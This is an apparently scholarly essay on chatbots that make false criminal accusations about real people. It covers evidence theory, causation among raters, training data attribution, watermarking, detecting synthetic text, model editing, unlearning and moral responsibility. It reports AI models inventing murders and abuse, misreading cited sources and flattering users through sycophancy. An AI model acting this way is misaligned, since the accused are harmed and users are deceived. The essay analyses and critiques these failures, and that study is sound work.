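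Thomson also explains why a true accusation can still be worthless. She imagines a man who flips a coin to decide whether to tell a friend "I know that *p* is true". The friend will lose something if he relies on this and *p* is false. The man has acted badly even if *p* is true, because he invited his friend to rely on him when he had nothing that guaranteed its truth. The more the friend stands to lose, the surer the speaker has to be. A confident chatbot answer also invites people to rely on it, but much of the loss from a false accusation falls on the accused.

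### Objections

Thomson accepts that individualised evidence isn't always more reliable than statistical evidence. An eyewitness can easily be wrong more often than a good statistic, so a court that insists on eyewitnesses may make more mistakes. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. The judge Richard Eggleston defended the rodeo's organisers because he thought it a greater injustice to refuse a remedy to the side with the odds in its favour.

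Another objection is that all evidence relies on group patterns. We believe an eyewitness because people with good eyesight and no motive to lie are usually right. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) describes the view that even a decision that seems to consider the individual is a disguised generalisation. If that is correct, relying on group patterns can't be wrong in itself, and the more important questions are how many people a generalisation misjudges and how hard it would be to improve.

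The proposed definitions also face technical objections. Sensitivity, a popular alternative to Thomson's account, requires that one would not have believed the accusation if it had been false. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, points out that no false verdict can meet this condition, even one a court reached carefully after many convincing witnesses made the same honest mistake. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) raises the same objection to the causal account and offers counterexamples to both. Martin Smith proposes asking instead whether the falsity of a belief would call for a special explanation. By this standard a chatbot's accusation is poor evidence, since an invented claim from a chatbot needs no more explanation than a losing lottery ticket. But the standard also seems to exclude DNA matches, which many courts rely on.

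These objections weaken the idea that bare statistics can never be enough, but they give little reason to believe Copilot. Defenders of statistical evidence have in mind true frequencies, such as the 501 of 1,000 rodeo spectators who did not pay. No comparable figure exists for Bernklau, because there is no known group of people like him of whom most have abused children. How often his name appears near the word "abuse" is a fact about texts, so even someone who would let the rodeo's organisers win has no reason to conclude from it that Bernklau is probably guilty.

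A better choice of group would count in his favour. Some people whose names appear in reports of abuse trials are offenders, but hardly any of those named as the report's author will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses this as the reference class problem, which arises because everyone belongs to many groups, and a trait can be more common in some than in others.

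Missing evidence can count in a person's favour too. The legal scholar David Kaye argued that the probability that a rodeo spectator climbed the fence is lower than 50.1 percent, because the organisers would have been somewhat more likely to find further evidence if the spectator had done so. The argument is stronger for Holmen, because a father's conviction for murdering two sons would have left court records and extensive press coverage. noyb searched the archives and found nothing, which is good evidence that the murders never took place.

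The search was possible because the false answer named a place, a month and the ages of the victims. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects to the rodeo example because courts start with a particular act and ask whether the defendant committed it, rather than starting with a person and looking for something he might have done. A chatbot asked "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" starts with the person. If its answer mentions no particular act, a reader has nothing to look up.

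A model can also describe a person by more than membership in one broad group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that predictive algorithms are useful because they combine many features of an individual, and that no purely statistical test can establish whether a score treated someone as a member of a particular group. Bjerring and Busch call the result of combining these features a "statistical individual". The answer about Holmen was individual in this sense, since few men have his name, home town and number of sons. These correct details made the claim about the murders more believable and more damaging, but they were no evidence for it.

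### One rater among a thousand

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the public prosecutor in Tübingen declined to press charges, saying that the author of the accusations wasn't a real person. But people still contribute to a text that has no human author, and the other sense of "group patterns" concerns those people.

How much difference does one contributor make? In the rating example, 600 of 1,000 people prefer the false answer, which multiplies its odds by $600/400 = 1.5$ in every round. With many candidates to choose from and no fresh human text, five rounds raise its frequency from 10 to 45.8 percent. If one of the 600 had never taken part, each round would multiply the odds by $599/400 = 1.4975$, and after five rounds they would be

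$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.4975^5 \approx 0.837$$

This is a frequency of 45.6 percent, so one person's choices in all five rounds account for about a fifth of a percentage point. If that person had preferred the true answer instead of staying away, the frequency would be 45.2 percent.

These small effects can't be added up to divide the result among the raters, because the effect of one rater's absence depends on how many others take part. One absence would have lowered the frequency by about 0.207 points, and 600 times that is 124 points. But if all 600 had stayed away, the frequency would have fallen by only 45.8 points, to zero. If 200 had stayed away, the two sides would have been equal and the frequency would have remained at 10 percent.

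### But-for causes and sufficient sets

Under the usual legal test, a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened but for that act. Suppose that after five rounds a user receives the false answer. Without one particular rater, the same random draw would have produced a different answer in only about one case in 220. Under this test, then, that rater almost never counts as a cause of the answer. The same is true of each of the other 599, although the false answer would never have appeared without them.

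The but-for test fails here because the outcome is overdetermined, meaning there are more than enough causes to produce it. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the house would have burned down without it, yet it would be absurd to conclude that no fire burned the house down.

The legal scholar Richard Wright offered a better test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the outcome, and that the set would not have been sufficient without it. Each fire passes the test, because that fire and the dry wooden house were together sufficient, and the house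 alone was not.

Ratings work the same way if the developer records only the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues report that many do. If 600 of 1,000 raters prefer the false answer, any 501 of their votes are enough to make it the recorded choice, but 500 would not guarantee a majority. Each of the 600 raters belongs to some such group of 501, so each is a cause by the NESS test. None is a but-for cause, because the false answer would still have won by 599 votes to 400 if one of them had not voted.

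When training uses the exact proportions, whether a rater counts as a cause depends on how one describes the outcome. Each of the 600 raters who preferred the false answer is a but-for cause of its frequency being 45.8 instead of 45.6 percent. None of them is a but-for cause of the frequency exceeding 40 percent, because 573 such raters are enough for that against the 400 who preferred the true answer. Under the NESS test, all 600 are causes of the frequency exceeding 40 percent, because each belongs to some group of 573 that would be too small without them. The 400 are not causes, because their choices made the false answer rarer.

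The NESS test is harder to apply to chatbots than to fires. A model draws its answers at random, so all 600 ratings and the developer's choices together are still not sufficient for the false answer that one user received. One can add the random draw to the set of conditions, or treat the raised probability of a false answer as the outcome. Either way, the raters remain among the causes.

The test is also very broad. It can count as causes the company that trained the model, the people who wrote the text it learned from and the user who asked the question. If Thorne is right about the training corpus, even Bernklau's own articles may be among the causes of the accusations against him. He did nothing wrong by writing them, so being a cause in this sense can't be enough for blame. But the test does undermine the argument that if no single person's absence would have prevented an output, nobody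 caused it.

### Tracing an output back to its sources

Removing one rater is easy in a thought experiment, but finding the real sources of an output is a technical problem, which researchers call training data attribution. The direct method is to delete a document, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Retraining a large model for each of billions of documents would cost far too much.

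Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang introduced them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). For an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and a training document $z$, the estimate is

$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(z)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The last factor is the direction in which the document pushes the weights during training, and the first is the direction that would make the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in each direction. If $I(z)$ is positive, giving the document slightly more weight in training should make the answer more likely.

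In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version of influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. When they reversed the order of the key phrases in a training text, its measured influence fell almost to zero, although a human reader would have found the same information in it.

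A document can also influence an answer without stating it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-weight model produced. Some influential passages stated the fact, but others only strengthened the model's general expectations about names or the kind of relation involved. An old keyword method was better than their influence-tracing method at finding passages that stated the fact. If the same holds for false accusations, the documents that most influenced an accusation might never mention the person accused.

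Influence functions have the same limitation as the but-for test. Both measure the effect of changing one thing while everything else stays the same. If 500 pages repeat a falsehood, each page may have very little influence, so a low score doesn't establish that a page was irrelevant.

Text matching is simpler. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, finds long passages in the answers of the institute's OLMo models that also appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. Its developers warn that a match doesn't establish that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the tool can't match paraphrases. For an accusation like the one against Bernklau, such a tool might find the description of the crime in a report about another man, which would help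 explain the mistake. If a model assembled the accusation from many sources, the tool might find only stock phrases.

Both methods need the training data, and influence functions also need the weights. OLMo's developers publish the data and the weights, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini do not. In Holmen's case, noyb told the BBC that OpenAI does not answer requests for access to personal data, so noyb couldn't find out what the system contained about him. Even with full access, an investigator might trace a falsehood to a page that another model had written. To trace it further, the investigator would need that model's training data too, and perhaps the private chat in which somebody obtained the text.

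### When few documents matter

Tracing a false answer to its source should be easier when the claim appears in very few places. If a model simply repeats the frequencies in its data, a false answer found in 500 of 1,000 relevant passages has a probability of 50 percent, and deleting one of the 500 lowers this to 49.95 percent. With only two relevant passages, one true and one false, the probability is also 50 percent, but deleting the false one lowers it to zero. The publisher of that page is then a but-for cause of the false answers, provided that the model would not generate the same claim without it. Most private people appear in few documents, so a single careless page about one of them may matter far more than one about a president.

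A planted falsehood may have an identifiable author even after it has spread widely. Osmanović Thunström's team invented the disease bixonimania and said so, so nobody had to analyze a model's weights to learn who started it. If the person who planted a claim stays silent, investigators may still find the earliest copy, the account that posted it, or a group of sites that published it together. The many people who later repeated the claim may each have made little difference, but they didn't start it.

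## Who is able to interrupt the loop

People can stop a falsehood without knowing who started it. A publisher can label or check text before posting it. A developer can filter crawled text, change how raters judge answers, or try to correct a particular claim after someone reports it. These measures differ greatly in cost, and some introduce new errors.

### Labels and watermarks

A crawler could easily avoid model-written text if the text were labelled. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies that provide generative AI should mark their output, including text. The code is voluntary but rests on binding legal duties, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*. Companies are expected to add machine-readable marks only where technically feasible. From 2 August 2026, AI-generated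 text published on matters of public interest must carry a clear label, according to a June 2026 notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*).

A written label disappears when someone copies only the text below it. A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key marks half of all tokens as "green" at each step, and the program makes green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can then count them. Human text of 400 tokens contains about 200 green ones, give or take 10, so 250 would be overwhelming evidence of a watermark. But false accusations often spread as single sentences, which can be too short for this test to work. A 16-token sentence with the same watermark would contain about 10 green tokens, while a human sentence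 of that length would contain about 8, give or take 2.

Paraphrasing also weakens a watermark, and someone who runs a downloaded model can usually leave out the step that adds it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues wrote in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that developers had not widely adopted watermarks. Even if every developer used them, watermarks would identify only where text came from, not whether it is true.

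### Detecting machine-written text

Without labels, a dataset maintainer has to infer the origin of text from the text itself. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for whole collections of documents. It combines the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and the amount by which three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They tend to disagree less about machine-written text. If $f$ is the list of these three measurements, $\mu$ their average in human text and $\Sigma$ a matrix describing how they normally vary together, the score is

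$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

A high score means that the collection is unlike the human reference text, after allowing for normal variation.

The score ranked 36 small test collections by their share of artificial text almost correctly (rank correlation 0.93). Ranking by vocabulary alone did better (0.97), but the artificial text consisted of repetitive templates, which are easy to spot. With text from real language models, the method gave the machine-written document the higher score in 82 to 96 percent of pairs, even when none of the three scoring models came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Those tests used only 12 documents of each kind and small, old or weak generators, so they show little about how well the method works on text from current chatbots.

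The false-positive rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. They aimed to flag 5 percent of clean documents, but a threshold based on 15 reference documents flagged 21 percent of legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. With another 100 documents for calibration, the rate was between 4 and 7 percent for every kind of text. This is useful to anyone building such a filter, though the researchers generated all the "human" texts except the computer code from templates.

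Computing time is a serious obstacle. Counting words takes at most a few hours of processor time per billion tokens, but running the three models took 3,674 to 7,047 hours per billion tokens on one processor core. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, would take 55 to 106 million hours. Graphics chips and better software would reduce this a great deal, and using the models only on borderline documents cut computing time by about 62 percent.

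### What filters remove by mistake

Figures from Visokay and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a filter would work on the web. They estimated that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contain AI text, and their main detector caught about 72 percent of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of human pages. If a developer filtered 1,000 pages and deleted every flagged one, about 236 of the 328 AI pages and 30 of the 672 human ones would be removed. AI text would still be on 12.5 percent of the remaining pages, and probably more, since text that a model has only edited is harder to detect.

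The same detector raises far more false alarms on pages that mix English with another language. A developer who applied it without adjustment would delete more than a quarter of the human-written pages of this kind. It may also wrongly flag second-language writing and plain-language texts for readers with disabilities, because both often use a smaller vocabulary, which raises the *SynthSentry* score. Myakala and colleagues did not test either kind of writing. They warn that pruning can reduce the range of subjects and people in a corpus, and they advise developers to monitor what it removes.

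A related problem arises if a developer uses a filter that keeps a claim only when many pages support it. If dozens of automated sites have copied an accusation and one person has published a denial, the filter will keep the accusation and delete the denial. It would also delete a minority's account of a political event, whether or not the account was accurate.

Deleting too much training data can cause falsehoods. Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a small collection of mostly artificial text, removed the highest-scoring pieces and trained a small model on the rest. Without filtering, the model recalled seven or eight of the facts, so the filter had no damage to repair. When they removed three quarters of the collection, the model recalled only five or six, because the filter had started deleting documents that contained the facts. On the web, a deleted page might be the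 only correct one about a private person, and a later model would then have to guess.

### Giving human text more weight

A developer can also keep the synthetic text but let it count for less. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* works out the best weight for a setting in which every round brings a new batch of real data, the previous model supplies synthetic data, and older real data are no longer available. If $\rho$ is the amount of real data divided by the amount of synthetic data, the best total weight for the real data is

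$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{\rho^2 + 4\rho} - \rho}{2}$$

With equal amounts of new real data and synthetic data, $w^*$ is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run squared error is then 38 percent lower than with the new real data alone. The synthetic data help because they preserve some information from real data that the developer has lost.

Pooling equal amounts of real and synthetic data gives the real data a weight of 50 percent, which is only slightly worse than the best weight. The difference grows when most of the data is synthetic. With ten times as much synthetic data as real data, pooling gives the real data a weight of 9 percent, while the best weight is 27 percent and roughly halves the error.

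These results concern random errors in fairly simple statistical models, but in the earlier recycling formula the same weight would also limit a falsehood that people prefer. With half the corpus synthetic and an amplification of 1.8, a claim found in 2 percent of human answers settled at 10 percent. If the human half counts for 62 percent of the training, the claim settles at about 4 percent. The developer needs labels or detectors to tell which text is synthetic, and any text they misclassify gets the wrong weight.

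Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues avoid this requirement. Models tend to assign high probabilities to the words in their own output, so their method skips any token in training to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9. They repeatedly trained models with about a billion weights on a mixture of regenerated and new human text. With ordinary training, accuracy on questions about the regenerated text fell below 75 percent between the first and second rounds. With their method, this took three rounds. They report this as a 2.3-fold delay, although their conclusion gives 1.7. On the whole mixture of old and new text, the gain was small, at 71.4 percent against 69.2 for a Llama model trained on Wikipedia. The method also can't recognise falsehoods. The model gives the words of an unfamiliar accusation a low probability, so it is still trained on them.

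### Checking claims and changing the ratings

Checking a claim before reusing it tests directly whether it is true, and the check doesn't have to be perfect. In the example with half the corpus synthetic, removing half of the false copies from the synthetic text would lower the amplification from 1.8 to about 0.9. The claim's share would then settle at 1.8 percent, slightly below its share in human text.

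Checking is easiest for authors who are about to publish, because they can look up a reference in minutes, while a developer would have to check billions of statements. Automatic checks reduce the work, but they may miss a real paper or find a page that repeats the invented reference. The second error occurred when ChatGPT wrongly identified as real a nonexistent paper that aarontay investigated. A useful check therefore needs a source that doesn't derive from the claim being checked.

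A developer could have people other than the prompt's author rate the answers, give them time and sources, and let them say that they can't tell which answer is true. It could also record the size of each majority, or apply the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived. If better checking shifted the majority from a false answer to the true one, training would make the false answer rarer instead of more common. Paying people to verify facts costs more than asking which answer they like, and it is uncertain how much verification would change their choices. The cheapest precaution may be a test for sycophancy before release, which OpenAI did not have when it released the GPT-4o update.

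### Blocking an answer or correcting a source

Once someone has reported a particular falsehood, such as the accusation against Turley, the quickest remedy is a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those containing the claim. A deployer can add one without access to the model's weights. But a filter for particular words misses paraphrases and translations, and a filter for Turley's name would also block true statements about him and about anyone else with that name. The falsehood also remains in the model and can reappear in any product that lacks the filter.

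If the claim came from a web page, the publisher can correct the page, or the deployer can exclude it from search. Either fix works only for the copies somebody finds. It also depends on the model reading the source correctly, which Bing failed to do when it repeated the accusation while citing an op-ed that denied it.

A deployer can go further and supply a correction whenever a relevant question comes in. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) compares this approach with methods that change the model's weights. In a long series of corrections to a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, a simple retrieval method called SCR produced the new answer 90 percent of the time. The best weight-editing method, AlphaEdit, did so 46 percent of the time, and an older one, ROME, 1 percent. Retrieval makes each answer slower, and even SCR correctly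 answered only 45 percent of questions that required reasoning from the corrected fact.

### Editing the weights

Many editing methods first identify the layers of the model that seem to matter most for a fact. They then adjust those weights until the model gives the new answer. Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for why this can damage unrelated abilities. Inside a layer, the model's activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activity by $c_k$ in direction $k$, the size of the shift relative to normal variation is

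$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical variation in that direction across $n$ inputs. A tiny shift can therefore be enormous in a direction where little normally happens, and many edits can add up. Higher values of $R_k$ went along with worse results for ROME and another common method, MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. The researchers call their theory a hypothesis that others could refute.

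The damage may be avoidable. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports stable results on six general tests, and the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. However, a model can keep its general abilities without fully incorporating the correction.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested this with 1,000 corrections to a Llama 3 model. They asked the model for each fact directly, then offered it the old and corrected answers as options. They also added a passage supporting one or the other.

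| Model | Gives the corrected answer | Picks it over the old one | Picks it after a passage for the old answer | Picks it after a passage for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% |

Two of the three editing methods mostly taught the model to produce the right words when asked directly. AlphaEdit also changed the model's choices, but it disturbed unrelated knowledge the most. A single passage supporting the old answer reversed nearly all of AlphaEdit's effect. The unedited model had written these passages, so the test resembles a situation in which a chatbot's web search finds an earlier model's version of the falsehood. A passage supporting the correction helped the unedited model more than any of the edits did.

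An edit also does not specify how the model should answer related questions. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that many models would fit the same edit but behave differently on complex tasks. A model trained to say that nobody accused Turley might still include him in a list of professors accused of harassment.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning aims to remove a claim without replacing it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that someone first has to identify the unwanted knowledge and write examples of it. The method therefore can't find falsehoods that nobody has reported.

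*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. After training with an older style of data, three methods seemed to work, since direct questions brought out only 4 to 16 percent of the facts. But 92 to 100 percent came back when the test also included questions that described the disaster without naming it and reversed questions, such as giving the number of seconds after liftoff and asking which shuttle broke apart. All the methods tested also damaged neighbouring knowledge. Accuracy on other facts about the same shuttle fell from 44 percent to 16 percent or less.

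Better training examples improved most of the methods, and the researchers' own method, JensUn++, did best. When the model had to forget four topics in turn, including Britney Spears's conservatorship, only 3 percent of the facts remained accessible. Questions in French or Spanish and attempts to trick the model revealed no more. The model learned to reply that it couldn't verify the information, while models trained with some other methods produced gibberish or, when asked about Spears, invented new scandals. Unlearning done badly can thus replace one harmful statement about a person with another that is false.

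Passing these tests doesn't prove that a fact is gone. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that no fixed set of questions can guarantee that it is, since one untested language or phrasing may bring the fact back. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) adds that training may change only how a model retrieves knowledge, a problem that is worse for people and things connected to many other facts, as a well-known professor is.

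The most thorough remedy is to delete the documents that contain the claim and retrain the model from scratch. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard but says it requires too much computation to be practical for modern language models. The developer would also have to find every copy and paraphrase of the claim. Even then, retraining may fail if the claim was never in the corpus. If ChatGPT assembled the story about Holmen from reports about other people, there is no document to delete, and a retrained model could invent a similar story. Training the model to say that it doesn't know about private individuals would address the cause more directly.

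### Later versions and downloaded copies

Developers and their customers often train a finished model further for a new task. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects earlier corrections in 254 configurations. In one, 1,000 edits made to a Llama 2 model with the editing method AlphaEdit had a success rate of 93 percent. After further training on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits, the rate fell to 50 percent. Results varied widely, and some edits to an older model, GPT-J, survived almost intact.

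*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that ordinary knowledge lasts longer because a model learns it from many differently worded texts, while an edit often relies on one phrasing and changes only a few layers. Repeating an edit may not restore it fully. When Gu and colleagues replaced their corrections with false answers and then made the corrections again, the model edited with AlphaEdit picked the right answer 57 percent of the time, down from 79.

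An edit to one model doesn't carry over to a successor trained from scratch. If the false pages are still in the corpus, the successor can learn the claim again, so the developer has to correct the data as well as the current model. Testing every new version against a list of known falsehoods would help.

The developer of a model with downloadable weights can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Old copies and adapted versions remain on other people's computers and can keep producing text that crawlers collect.

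### What each party can see, change and afford

The table's last column is a rough judgement based on the work each measure takes, since the studies above measured few of these costs.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The answer, and its sources if the chatbot searched the web | What they repeat, rate or report | Checking an occasional important claim |
| Rater | The answers to compare and the instructions | Their own choices, which have little effect individually | A careful check only if the developer pays for the time |
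| Publisher | Its own drafts, and usually whether a model helped write them | Labels, corrections and the decision to publish | Checking individual articles, but hardly thousands of automated pages |
| Deployer | Complaints, and the documents its system retrieves | Blocks, sources and the choice of model; the weights only if it runs its own copy | Blocks and source corrections, but rarely retraining |
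| Developer | Training data, ratings, weights and test results | Almost every stage of its own models, but not copies that others have downloaded | Filters, better ratings and tests for known falsehoods; seldom a full retraining for one claim |
| Crawler or dataset maintainer | Pages, addresses and any labels, but seldom who or what wrote the text | Which pages to keep and what to record about their origin | Simple statistics on everything, and costly detectors on a part |

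## Whether anyone is morally responsible

A developer can change far more of the loop than a user or a rater can, but being able to prevent a harm is not the same as being to blame for it. Blame usually requires more, and some people conclude from these further requirements that nobody is to blame for the loop's falsehoods. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it, had control over it and knew what they were doing.
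2. No individual in the loop meets all three conditions.
3. Therefore no individual is to blame.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the claim about individuals in the loop looks plausible at first. A rater's choices make almost no difference to what a model later writes. A user who repeats a false answer may not know that it is false. The engineers who trained ChatGPT had more control than anyone, but presumably none of them knew that it would accuse Jonathan Turley.

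The argument is about moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, but a court can sometimes make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

### Many small contributions

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called one part of this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had a valid excuse.

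In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), a paper on machine learning that she co-wrote, summarises them. Many people contribute to a program, so it is hard to see who caused a failure. Developers treat errors as "bugs" that no software can avoid. People blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. Companies own software but deny responsibility for it in their terms of service. The word "hallucination" can work like "bug" by making a false accusation sound unavoidable, even though developers can train models to answer "I don't know".

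Nissenbaum worried that nobody would step forward to answer for a harm, either because they were honestly puzzled or to avoid blame. That can happen even when several people are to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had several weaknesses. It is hard to say how much each person was to blame, but it would be wrong to conclude that none of them was responsible.

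Someone who contributed only a little may still say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse works for one person, it may have to work for everyone who could have done the same thing, which would leave nobody responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each is fully but not solely responsible for the death. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it.

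Most contributors to the loop do much less than an assassin who fires a fatal bullet. When several acts cause a harm only in combination, Kiener thinks each person's degree of responsibility depends on one's view of causation. If causation is a transfer of energy, each person is less responsible than either of two assassins who both fire fatal bullets, because no single act was enough to cause the harm. If causation means making a difference to the outcome, each person is more responsible than either assassin, because the harm wouldn't have happened without that person's act. Kiener holds that on either view, a small contribution doesn't remove a person's responsibility.

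Whether anyone can be held responsible also depends on how the harm is described. Thompson notes that it may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but easier to find out who failed to take the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, no individual caused the spread of false claims on the web, but particular people at OpenAI decided to release the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. We can ask what those people knew and what else they could have done.

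### Control over a machine that learns

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. If an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it has a fault, the manufacturer is. But a learning machine can change its behaviour during use. Matthias imagines an elevator that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He also thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, which leaves a responsibility gap.

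*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents, programs that pursue goals with limited supervision. Neither the developer nor the user who gave the agent its task can predict what it will do.

Matthias's elevator never stops learning, but a language model's weights normally change only when a developer decides to train it further. Matthias is right that developers can't tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting its weights, but they can test a language model before release. A chatbot that searches the web is more like the elevator, because its answer about someone can change overnight when a new page appears.

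Having no control at the moment of harm isn't always an excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't steer during the seizure, but had chosen to drive knowing that one was possible. The chapter concludes that people who take a risk are responsible for it. This is too broad as a rule about blame. Every driver knowingly takes some risk of an accident, yet few people would blame a careful, healthy driver for an accident that reasonable care couldn't have prevented. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because the risk was unusually high and avoidable.

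Developers also influence which kinds of error their models make. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, because a false alarm is less dangerous. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot about a private citizen, an unnecessary "I don't know" does far less harm than an invented murder conviction. If Kalai and colleagues are right that the usual tests reward guessing, a developer who trains a model to do well on them makes the more dangerous error more likely. The developer can't predict which particular falsehood the model will invent but has some control over how often it guesses.

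### Foreseeing the kind of error

Matthias rejects the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict errors statistically, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators work almost perfectly is no guarantee against a failure. Thompson, by contrast, requires only that an executive should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, not that the executive could foresee a particular subordinate's specific mistake. Safety failures, for example, are likely when a company has strong incentives to finish a job quickly. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

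How much a person must have foreseen to be blamed depends on what they are being blamed for. A shop that sells kitchen knives can foresee that somebody will eventually use one as a weapon, but this doesn't make the shop responsible for every stabbing. A developer that can foresee errors in general has a duty to take general precautions, such as testing how often its model generates false criminal accusations when users ask about private people. A developer that skips such a test is to blame for skipping it and, to some extent, for the harm the test would probably have prevented. The developer would be much more to blame for a particular accusation if someone had warned it about that accusation and it had done nothing.

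Some people who contribute to a harm may still be unable to foresee it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that lack of control alone doesn't create a responsibility gap, but accepts that there may be one when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Turley could hardly have guessed that a chatbot would repeat the accusation against him using his op-ed denying it as a source. Microsoft could more easily have foreseen this, since misreading a source is an obvious way for a search chatbot to go wrong.

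### If nobody is to blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises part of his reasoning as a dilemma. If one can trace responsibility for a machine's actions to people, there is no gap. If one can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, there is still no gap, because the demand to blame someone was mistaken. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer also argue against the gap, because they think everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to deal with new technology.

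In the second half of his dilemma, Tigard grants that nobody is to blame but denies that anything is missing. *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the dispute to an older one about how important reactive attitudes are to responsibility. These are feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that people have in response to how others treat them. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as the murderer of his children, might well feel resentment even if no one deserved it. On Tigard's view, his resentment would be an understandable mistake.

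*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that a gap might be tolerable even if it existed. Blaming people helps to prevent further harm and affirms the victim's dignity, but there are other ways to do both. For example, a programmer can repair a system without anyone being punished, and people can honour a dead soldier with a funeral without naming a culprit. For Holmen, the equivalents might be a repair that works and a public correction, though somebody still has to provide them.

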